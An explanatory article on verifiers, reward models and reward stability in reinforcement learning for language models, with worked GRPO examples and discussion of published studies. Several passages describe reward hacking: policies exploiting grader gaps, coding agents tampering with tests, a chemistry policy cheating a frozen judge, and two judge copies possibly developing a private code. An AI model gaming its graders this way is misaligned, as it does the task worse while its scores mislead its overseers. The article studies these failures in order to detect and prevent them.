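# Fixed verifiers and stable reward functions in reinforcement learning

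## Rewards, graders and two kinds of stability

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by scoring what it tries. A rule turns the system's behaviour into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The methods developed through work on games and robot control. Since the early 2020s, developers have also used them late in the training of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents.

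The scoring rule stands in for what the developers want, such as correct proofs, working software or helpful advice. The algorithm receives only the scores, and over a long training run these can go wrong in two ways. The rule may start giving a different score to the same piece of work, or it may stay the same while the work changes into a kind that it scores inaccurately. People might call either one an unstable reward, but the two problems have different causes and require different checks.

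### Once round the training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Each round of training starts with a batch of prompts, such as competition maths problems. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, drawn at random according to its probabilities, and a *grader* gives each response a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. The updated policy generates the responses in the next round.

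*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, reports that each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each. R1-Zero, the earlier of the two, was trained for 10,400 steps. That makes more than five million graded responses, far too many for people to check, so most of the grader's mistakes affect training without anyone noticing.

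What the loop tries to raise is the average reward under the policy:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)], where the prompt x comes from the training set and the response y comes from the policy π.

R is the *reward function*, the rule that turns a prompt and a response into a number, and E is the average over many draws. Practical versions usually subtract a penalty, as in the standard objective given in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point.

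The policy supplies y in the formula, so an error in R on responses that the policy never produces has no effect. The same error can matter a great deal if training makes those responses common.

The update itself needs a baseline, since a reward of 1 means little until one knows what the policy usually gets. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the responses to one prompt with each other. If n responses get rewards r₁ to rₙ, the *advantage* of response i is

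Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. A positive advantage makes the response likelier and a negative one makes it less likely, and the algorithm caps how far a single update can profit from shifting a probability.

In a group of 16 responses where 4 pass with reward 1 and 12 fail with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one response passes, its advantage is about +3.87, so training strongly reinforces that response even if the grader was wrong to pass it. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

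### Three kinds of grader

A *verifier* checks a response against a stated criterion. For maths problems, DeepSeek's verifier compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases. Somebody therefore has to supply a reference answer or a set of tests for every prompt. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

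A *reward model* is a neural network that learns to predict how good a response is, usually from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher, and its scores then serve as the reward in training. It needs only the prompt and the response to give a score, so it can grade a poem or a piece of advice. Training it first requires collecting many comparisons. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, using another language model in place of human labellers.

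An *AI judge* is a general language model instructed to grade responses. It reads the prompt, the response and often a rublic, which is a written list of criteria. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, uses such judges to grade web pages written by a coding model, with separate criteria for function, visual quality and layout. A judge can also be given a reference answer, which makes it much more accurate. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one judge, Llama 4 Scout, classified 90% of responses correctly with the reference answer and 74% without it.

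A language model judge can be more accurate than a rule-based verifier. On problems with numerical answers, Yan and colleagues found that a widely used rule-based checker was right 83.6% of the time, against 97.6% for the best prompted language model. The advantages of a verifier are that it takes little compute and that confident wording in a response cannot change the result of comparing two numbers.

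The reward function also includes more than the program or network at its centre. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the method for combining scores as parts of it. So a *fixed verifier*, in the full sense, is one whose code, data, settings and surroundings all stay the same during training.

### Why verifiers spread after 2024

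RLHF was the standard recipe when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the verifier-based variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the response is verifiably correct and 0 if not. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them school and competition maths and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. They trained with PPO; RLVR does not depend on GRPO, because the term refers to the source of the reward.

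The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's, but the results were noisier than with the verifier alone. They cite earlier work that used answer-checking as a reward for maths, and do not claim to have invented the method.

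DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous two months later. R1-Zero was trained with rule-based rewards and no worked examples from humans at this stage, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Tülu 3 stage as a precursor of such reasoning models.

DeepSeek kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks because, in its experience, they are open to *reward hacking* in large-scale training, where the policy raises its reward by exploiting the grader's flaws while doing the intended task worse or not at all. It added that retraining the reward models to keep up would take a lot of computation and complicate the pipeline. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement-learning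 stage. Its evidence of hacking is a chart in which the helpfulness reward climbs while performance on programming-contest problems falls. Because the chart concerns a helpfulness grader, it is better evidence for caution about learned rewards than for how much rule-based rewards helped in maths.

### What a verifier can get wrong

Rules are harder to exploit than learned scores in some respects, but they can still give wrong results. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that reads a list of numbers and prints the median, which is the middle value of the sorted list or, if the list has even length, usually the average of the two middle values. The verifier runs the program on lists of one, three and five numbers and compares the printed text with the expected text. Nobody thought to include a list of even length, so the verifier would pass a program that gets only odd-length lists right.

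One response sorts the list and prints the element at the halfway position. For 1, 2, 3, 10 it prints 3, but the median is 2.5. It still passes every test. A wrong response that the verifier passes is an *accepted error* (a false positive). Another response finds the correct median for every list but is rejected because it prints "2.0" where the verifier expects "2", which makes it a *false negative*. Cai and colleagues give a maths example in which a checker rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3.

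Cai and colleagues write ρ₀ for the probability that a wrong response passes and ρ₁ for the probability that a correct one fails. They cite an analysis of a maths dataset in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. That figure is easy to confuse with ρ₁, but it is a share of the rejected responses rather than of the correct ones, so ρ₁ could be much lower or higher depending on how often the policy is right.

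Both errors directly affect the advantage. In the group of 16 with four passes, a halfway-position program among the four gets the same +1.73 as the three correct ones, and a correct program that prints "2.0" gets the same −0.58 as the failures. Accepted errors can then grow over a run.

Such gaps are hard to screen out. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that builds verifiers from real software repairs on the code-sharing site GitHub and keeps a verifier only if it rejects the code from before the repair and accepts the repaired code. This filter is sensible, but it tests each verifier on only two programs, and a policy will write thousands of others. Human reviewers found tests that had little to do with the stated task, and some that required a typo in the output, so a correctly spelled response would fail.

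### Reward drift and loss of validity

*Reward drift* is a change in the score that the grader gives to the same input. Suppose that halfway through the median run, an engineer notices the "2.0" problem and makes the verifier compare numbers instead of text. A program that scored 0 before the fix now scores 1. The reward function has drifted, even though the new scores are better and the policy may not have changed. Drift can also happen when nobody changes the code, for instance when a slow but correct program passes on an idle machine and times out on a busy one.

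In the opposite case, *loss of validity*, the grader is unchanged, but its scores track the intended goal less well on the responses that the policy now produces. Suppose the original median verifier grades 100 responses from early in training. Forty-five are fully correct, 10 use the halfway-position shortcut, and 45 fail. Many of the failures are programs that try to handle even-length lists separately but have a bug in the extra code. The shortcut needs less code, so it passes more reliably, and training favours it. Late in the run, 28 of 100 responses are correct, 70 use the shortcut and 2 fail. The pass rate has risen from 55% to 98%, while true correctness has fallen from 45% to 28%. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary. The verifier would still pass the same 55 early responses if it graded them again, so its scores have not drifted.

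Learned graders can lose validity in the same way. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that cannot represent human judgement exactly learns the approximation that best fits the responses in its training data. When the policy moves to other responses, a different approximation would fit best, and the old one leads to wrong updates. This problem is called covariate shift, and even unlimited data from the original response distribution does not fix it. The paper attributes overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher reward still brings better true performance, to this shift.

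*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy keeps getting more capable. The claim is plausible for its examples, which are coding agents that can search for leaked solutions or tamper with tests. It is less clear that every task offers such openings within the length of an actual run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge graded a small model for 100 steps, and all 25,600 samples were also checked against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of hacking. However, 100 steps with a small model is a mild test, and it does not show what would happen over ten thousand steps.

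The obvious way to restore lost validity is to update the grader. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with its learned reward model, on the grounds that an old one may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. In each round, the team retrained the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, and then continued training the policy against the new version. This deliberately introduces drift, since an identical solution could get a different reward in the next round.

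## Why an experiment needs the same reward throughout

A team that retrains its reward model between rounds, as DeepSeekMath did, can still plot average reward against training steps, and the line will probably rise. But average reward depends on both the policy's responses and the reward model that scores them. If only the policy changed between two points, it explains the difference, but if both changed, the plot can't show how much each contributed.

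### Re-scoring the old and new policies

Suppose the old policy averages 0.60 under the old grader. After more training and a grader update, the new policy averages 0.70 under the new grader, an apparent gain of 0.10. To find out where the gain came from, the team needs two scores that training didn't produce, the new policy's score under the old grader and the old policy's score under the new one. Suppose these are 0.62 and 0.68, respectively.

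| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| New policy | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The score rises by 0.02 down either column, where only the policy changes, and by 0.08 across either row, where only the grader changes. So 0.08 of the 0.10 increase came from the grader, and the policy improved by only a fifth of what the curve suggested.

Writing S(p, g) for the average score of policy p under grader g, the total change splits like this:

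S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)].

The first bracket is the policy's gain under the old grader, and the second is the effect of the new grader on the new policy's responses. One could also change the grader first and the policy second. Both orders give the same result here, but they can differ. If the old policy had scored 0.61 instead of 0.68 under the new grader, the policy's gain would be 0.02 under the old grader and 0.09 under the new one.

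Changing a verifier can easily affect two policies' scores differently. The median verifier of the previous section rejected "2.0" until an engineer made it compare numbers. If the policy had started printing decimals in the meantime, the fix would raise the new policy's score a lot but barely change the old policy's. The team then couldn't give a single figure for how much of the improvement came from the grader, so it should report the new policy's gain over the old one under each grader and say which grader it trusts more.

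The general rule is to score every saved checkpoint (a copy of the model's parameters at some point in training) with every version of the grader. Each checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts once, the team stores the responses, and every grader version then scores them. Because all the graders score identical responses, differences between their scores for the same checkpoint cannot come from chance variation in how the responses were generated.

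A difference down a column can still be due to chance. With pass-or-fail rewards and 1,000 independent responses from each policy, the standard error of the difference between 0.60 and 0.62 is about 0.022, so chance alone could explain the policy's gain in the example. The grader's effect of 0.08 has a standard error below 0.01 if the new grader only turns failures into passes. A team might therefore be sure that its new grader passes more responses without knowing whether its policy has improved.

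Re-scoring requires keeping the old graders runnable, including their code, model weights, prompts and settings, and for programming tasks the environment in which the tests ran. It takes little compute compared with training. Researchers also need an anchor set, a frozen collection of human-labelled items, to find out which grader version is closer to human judgement, because re-scoring does not measure this.

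### How old rewards stay in the learner

Re-scoring corrects the measurement, but the new policy still learned from a mixture of two rewards. Some algorithms also keep using the old scores long after the grader has changed.

PPO compares each response's reward with a prediction from a second network. If that network has learned to predict 0.60 and a new grader gives the same responses 0.68, the average reward is 0.08 above the prediction until the network adjusts. With a stricter grader, the average reward falls below the prediction. When the prediction depends only on the prompt, these errors do not change the expected update, because the same number is subtracted from the reward of every response to that prompt, but they do make each update noisier.

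The damage is greater when an algorithm uses its own estimates in place of rewards it has not yet received, as many methods for games and robots do. Suppose an agent walks through four rooms and gets a reward of 1 for leaving the last. It has learned to expect a reward of 1 from every room onward, so each room has a value of 1. The designer then cuts the final reward to 0. As the agent leaves each room, it updates that room's value to match the next room's. The first walk corrects only room four, the second corrects room three, and room one keeps its old value until the fourth walk. Real systems move each estimate only part of the way at each update, so the old reward affects their estimates for longer.

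Stored experience causes a similar problem. Many algorithms record each step and its reward, then train on these records many times so that they need fewer new trials. If the reward function changes, the records may contain two different rewards for the same action in the same situation.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model that kept learning from human comparisons. Because the reward changed during training, they preferred methods that are robust to such changes. They chose policy-gradient algorithms, which learn mainly from fresh experience but need a lot of it.

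Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) developed PEBBLE, which reuses stored experience for efficiency and recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. In their test on a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling clearly improved learning. It requires a record of what the robot saw and did, which the new reward model can score again, so a team that has kept only the scores can't relabel. The value estimates also remain out of date until further training corrects them, so relabelling reduces the damage from planned grader updates but doesn't eliminate it.

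GRPO is less affected by grader changes because its baseline comes from the current group alone, so a change that adds the same amount to every reward in the group cancels out. It can still go wrong if the grader changes partway through a group. For example, if the old version gives 0 to eight of 16 equally good responses and the new version gives 1 to the other eight, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The first eight then get an advantage of −1 and the other eight get +1, so training reinforces the responses that the new version graded. A system that spreads grading over many machines should therefore record which grader version produced each score.

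### A judge frozen on purpose

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to leave the grader alone. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, did so with a grader that they could easily have let change. They trained chemistry language models on tasks that run in both directions, such as describing a molecule in words and reconstructing the molecule from the description. The policy writes a description y of a molecule x. A second copy of the same model then reads y, and the reward depends on how probable that copy considers the original molecule:

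r(y) = (1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y),

where x₁ to x_L are the symbols of the molecule's written formula. A vague description such as "The molecule is a triglyceride" fits many molecules, so it earns little. Nobody has to supply a correct description.

Training updates the copy of the model that writes descriptions and leaves the copy that reads them frozen. If both changed, the reward could rise because the reader had become better at guessing, even if the descriptions hadn't improved. The two copies could even develop a private code that no chemist would understand.

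Kong and colleagues overstate their case when they call the frozen judge a "strict control variable" and claim that it proves the improvement comes from the round-trip objective. Freezing the judge removes one rival explanation, but their experiments do not show that it gives better models, because they did not train a version with a moving judge. They list joint training of the policy and judge as unexplored.

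Their better evidence comes from a comparison that kept the same training setup and varied the reward. On molecule descriptions with reference texts, their already fine-tuned model scored 0.385 on BLEU-2, which measures how many words and word pairs a text shares with the reference. GRPO with standard text metrics as the reward raised this to 0.418, and adding the round-trip reward raised it to 0.492. The reference texts do not depend on the judge, so the comparison does not rely on the judge's own assessment.

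The frozen judge could still be fooled. In retrosynthesis, the policy must name chemicals that could be used to make a given product. It can cheat by repeating the product, because the judge can then easily recover the original input. Kong and colleagues blocked this with a format check that requires several distinct, valid chemicals. With the check, 32.3% of answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 15.7% without it.

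They also tried an iterative version, where the two directions swap roles after each phase and the improved model becomes the next frozen judge. The reward function stays the same within a phase but changes between phases, so a reward of −0.5 in phase one may not mean the same as −0.5 in phase two. They plotted similarity to reference answers across the phases, which avoids this problem.

### Two verifiers, one set of runs

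Even when the grader never changes, whether accuracy rose can depend on which grader the team chose. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, which compared ways of training small language models on maths problems in 1,668 runs on six models. Maths models usually put their final answer in a typeset box. The default verifier read the number in the box or, if there was no box, the last number in the response. A strict verifier accepted only boxed answers.

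The default verifier gives no extra reward for drawing the box, and some policies gradually stopped drawing it. In one set of three runs with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, two ended with strict accuracies of 0.165 and 0.077 while their lenient accuracy stayed high. Those runs were not plain GRPO, because they also had a reward term that favoured shorter correct solutions. That term cannot be the whole explanation, because another Qwen3-4B run without it ended at 0.004 by the strict verifier and 0.814 by the lenient one, although that run used a filter to choose its training problems.

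If a team had evaluated that last policy first with the strict verifier and then with the lenient one, its measured accuracy would have risen from almost zero to over 80% without any training in between.

Singh and colleagues describe the loss of boxes as drift, but it is different from reward drift, because each verifier would give the same response the same score at the start and end of the run. The policies changed in a way that only one of the verifiers could detect. A missing box matters little to a person reading the solution, but a program that extracts boxed answers will find nothing. The lenient rule can also pass a response whose last number matches the reference by accident.

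The choice of verifier also affected which training method looked better. Singh and colleagues compared plain GRPO at twice the usual learning rate with a method that selects training problems of medium difficulty, both on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The doubled-rate GRPO runs were half a percentage point ahead under the lenient verifier, effectively a tie, but 6.9 points behind under the strict one. The two verifiers disagreed by more than 10 points in 49 of the 408 evaluations of these runs. A disagreement that large could easily hide the problem-selection method's gain over ordinary GRPO on this model, which was only 1.7 points.

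They then reran the comparison with the strict verifier supplying the reward. The difference measured by the lenient verifier was now 0.03 points, and the two verifiers never disagreed by more than 10 in the faster runs' 408 evaluations. This confirmed the tie, which the original runs could not have established.

The strict reward does not seem to have reduced accuracy. On the hardest problems, Qwen3-4B trained with the lenient reward had a large gap between the verifiers in 16 of 204 evaluations. With the strict reward it had none, and its lenient accuracy was 0.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +3.6. This interval rules out a large loss but not a small one. The experiments used small models and problems with numerical answers, so the result may not hold for tasks where a strict format is harder to satisfy. Logging both strict and lenient accuracy for every run takes little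 effort and would have revealed the missing boxes early.

### When a meaningless reward also works

Even if the grader stays constant, the checkpoints are all scored the same way, and accuracy clearly rises, the policy might have improved with almost any reward. Testing this requires a control run with a reward that contains no useful information.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such controls in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4. The wrong-answer reward was as fixed as any verifier, because it compared each response with a stored answer that never changed. Without these controls, a team would have credited its verifier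 with all 29.1 points.

The random result is particularly odd because a coin toss gives every response the same chance of a reward. Under GRPO, any given response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size, so the updates should cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, GRPO's cap on each update. Suppose the cap allows a new probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. Once a token (a word or part of a word) rises above 1.2 times its old probability, positive advantages have no effect, but negative ones still lower its probability. Once it falls below 0.8 times, only positive advantages have an effect, and they raise its probability. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping can only favor raising its probability. Random rewards therefore make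 likely choices more likely. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason by writing program code, which correlates with correct answers in this model, and training raised the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, gives two rival explanations for why models improve under random rewards. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation is that strong models improve for reasons unrelated to clipping, since the clipping effect is too small to provide a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

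*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible responses. It also reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and concludes that its training data was not contaminated. That is weaker evidence than the reconstruction test, because the list of sources may be incomplete and the test could be contaminated even if the training problems are not.

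The starting model and the prompt also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, once with an instruction to solve a maths problem and once without. The two runs developed differently, although the reward was equally uninformative in both. According to the paper, a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates then happen to reinforce it.

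Contamination seems to explain much of the MATH-500 result, given the size of the reconstruction gap. It does not explain everything, and the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models, so *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. It reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Whatever the explanation, a claim that a particular reward taught a model something needs a constant reward, a random-reward control, a second model family and test problems more recent than the model.

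### OpenAI Five and the fresh run

Some projects cannot keep the whole setup fixed throughout. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe one in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI Five, their system for the team video game Dota 2, trained over ten months and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. During training, they changed the reward structure, the network's inputs and its architecture. They also added game mechanics that they had at first left out, and the game's publisher released new versions. They used a procedure they called surgery more than twenty times to carry the trained network over to each new setup. They report that most of the reward function dated from the start of the project, with minor adjustments when the game changed.

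Because the setup had changed during training, nobody could tell from the training curve whether the final setup was enough to produce a champion or whether the system's skill depended on training with the earlier versions. So the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the environment and the network. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

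Both systems trained on a reward that included a term for winning, but who wins a game does not depend on how the team weighted that reward, so earlier edits to it could not distort the comparison. The result shows that the final setup was sufficient, and it suggests that ten months of edits had left the original system worse than it could have been. Rerun removed all the edits at once, so it cannot show which one was responsible. Testing them one by one would have taken much longer. The team roughly estimated that starting afresh after each of the twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10.

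## Which changes to a reward matter

Some changes to a reward do not require a new run like Rerun, because they cannot change what a policy learns. Doubling every score, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Two reward functions can also have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can reach places A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks A first and C above B. The agent goes to A under either reward, so its behavior doesn't show that the learned reward is wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least.

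A stricter standard is that both rewards rank all policies the same way by average reward. A team also needs to know whether the two rewards produce the same training updates, which depends on the algorithm.

### Shifts, scales and flipped verdicts

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so it ignores some changes entirely. Here are three sets of rewards for the same four responses:

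| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 5, 3, 3, 5 | 4 | 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |

The second row doubles each reward and adds 3. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule in *RRC*. If every reward r becomes br + d, with b positive, the mean becomes b × mean + d and the standard deviation becomes b × std. The d cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the b cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Because GRPO does this separately for each prompt, b and d can differ between prompts.

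In the third row, the grader scores only the second response differently, yet all four advantages change. The advantages of the first and fourth responses shrink by almost half, although their rewards are unchanged.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, any change that keeps passes above failures is a shift and a positive scaling, so only changes that flip a verdict affect the updates. With a grader that has more levels, changing the rewards can alter the updates even if the responses stay in the same order. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the middle response an advantage of zero, but raising the top reward to 4 lowers that advantage to about −0.39, so training discourages the middle response.

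Other algorithms are more sensitive to the scale of the reward. When the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a correct response in their PPO training, so a given β was, other things equal, a tenth as strong as it would have been with a reward of 1. GRPO, as DeepSeek describes it, normalises the rewards first and applies the penalty separately, so the scale of the reward does not affect the balance between reward and penalty.

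GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. Almost equal rewards cause more trouble, because random variation in an AI judge's scores can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. For example, if the judge gives 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the advantages are practically the same as for 1, 0, 0 and 1.

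The invariance also fails when a team sums several reward terms and rescales only one. Suppose one response is correct but badly formatted and another is wrong but well formatted. If correctness and good formatting each earn 1 point, the responses tie, and doubling the points for correctness puts the first ahead.

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues multiplied a ranking-based reward by a factor α and, in some runs, added 1 for correct formatting. Performance was stable for α between 0.05 and 0.5 and gradually declined above 1. They suggest that a large α amplifies noise, but they also prove that α cancels when the ranking reward is the only term. If the test runs included the formatting reward, a simpler explanation may be that a large α made that reward negligible by comparison.

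### Adding hints without changing the goal

Games and robot tasks take many steps, and the designer can reward each one. Adding even a constant to every step's reward is therefore risky, because it can change which behavior earns the most. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) uses a maze where each step costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and an attempt ends after 1,000 steps. The shortest route takes 41 steps and earns 59 points. If the designer added 2 points to every step, the shortest route would earn 141 and wandering until time ran out would earn 1,000.

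Designers add rewards for intermediate steps because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to find the goal. In a 1990s simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm, a cyclist that earned points for progress towards its destination learned to ride in a loop and collect points indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

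F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Summed over an episode of T steps, with each step discounted, the extra rewards come to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel, because the agent gains each one on arriving at a state and loses it on leaving. Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, so it cannot favour one policy over another. The other remaining term, the discounted potential of the latest state, shrinks to zero in an endless task with γ below 1. In a task that ends, the designer should give final states a potential of zero, or this term may favour some endings over others.

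If four rooms have potentials 1, 2, 3 and 4, the exit has potential 0, and γ = 1, walking straight through earns +1, +1, +1 and −4, a total of −1. An agent that goes back a room loses a point and regains it on returning, so its total is also −1. The cyclist could gain points by looping because it was rewarded for approaching the destination and not penalized for riding away.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's starting estimates of how good each action is, which experience can then correct.

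When a language model receives one score per response, each episode effectively has one step. The finished response has zero potential, so potential-based shaping only subtracts a constant for each prompt, which GRPO cancels. A bonus that depends on the response, such as one for brevity, can change which response is best because it does not have this form.

### When the hints change during training

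The original proof assumed that potentials stay fixed. Devlin and Kudenko showed that they can change, provided that each one enters the sum as it was when the agent visited the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the arrival times. If a room had potential 2 when the agent entered and the designer raises it to 5 before the agent leaves, leaving must still cost 2. The intermediate terms then cancel as before, and the total reward differs from the unshaped total only by the first state's potential.

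One test in the maze used a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a square. The agent still learned the 41-step route, but more slowly. The same happened with potentials that drew it away from the goal. In a coordination game, two agents without shaping learned the best joint strategy in less than a tenth of cases. Random shaping raised this share by changing what they explored. The agents always settled on a strategy that was stable without shaping, meaning neither could gain by changing its own choices alone.

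Changing potentials can still ruin training. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026), a small language model translated an operator's instructions into five weights, for aims such as avoiding collisions. The potential of a state was the sum of five fixed measurements, multiplied by these weights. Teams of three agents trained for 100,000 episodes with QMIX, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, in this case from the latest 5,000 episodes.

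In the first condition, the language model produced new weights before every episode. The weights could change because the instruction had changed or because the model's output is partly random. The second condition kept the weights fixed within long phases. The third smoothed them by combining one-fifth of the new weights with four-fifths of the previous ones. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

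| Task | No shaping | New weights each episode | Frozen within phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering three landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Gathering food together | 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| A three-a-side StarCraft battle | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Changing the weights every episode ruined performance on the landmark task in all five runs. It did no visible harm in the food task, perhaps because agents without shaping almost never succeeded there. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on how well agents perform without shaping, but they present this as a hypothesis because they tested only one task at each performance level.

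They partly blame the failure of potentials to cancel, but the weights changed only between episodes, so the hints within each episode still cancelled. The conflict must arise when the algorithm learns from episodes with different weights. Outdated records may be one cause, since none of the conditions recomputed stored rewards as PEBBLE does. However, smoothing adopts most of a new instruction within about ten episodes, so it also leaves thousands of outdated records in the store, yet it still works well. The rapid fluctuation between episodes may therefore have done more harm than the age of the records.

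The choice of algorithm also matters. When Keddouri and colleagues replaced QMIX's way of combining the agents' estimates with a simple sum, shaping with new weights each episode gave 75.2% on the landmark task, compared with 80.0% without shaping. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

### Rewards that move with the policy

A reward can also change without a person or program modifying it, if the grader compares each response with the policy's own output. Wang and colleagues describe a common way of using a judge that is better at comparing than at scoring. The current policy writes its most likely answer to a prompt, and the reward for a sampled response is the probability that the judge prefers it to that answer. That answer gets better as the policy improves, so a response that earned 0.8 early in training might earn 0.4 later, even though the judge and the response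 are the same.

Their derivation separates the two effects of an update. If π is the policy and θ stands for its parameters, the gradient (the direction that raises average reward fastest) is

∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)] + E[∇r(x, y)],

where all the gradients are with respect to θ. The first term makes high-reward responses more likely. The second exists because changing θ also changes the answers used for comparison, and it is zero for a fixed reward. Standard algorithms treat rewards as plain numbers and compute only the first term, so the practical problem is that the target shifts after every update.

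GRPO corrects for some of the shift in rewards that stronger opponents cause. Suppose four responses each face eight opponents and win 6, 4, 4 and 6 times. If stronger opponents reduce every count by 2, the advantages do not change. But if they reduce the counts to 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the fourth gets −0.58, although the two tied against the weaker opponents.

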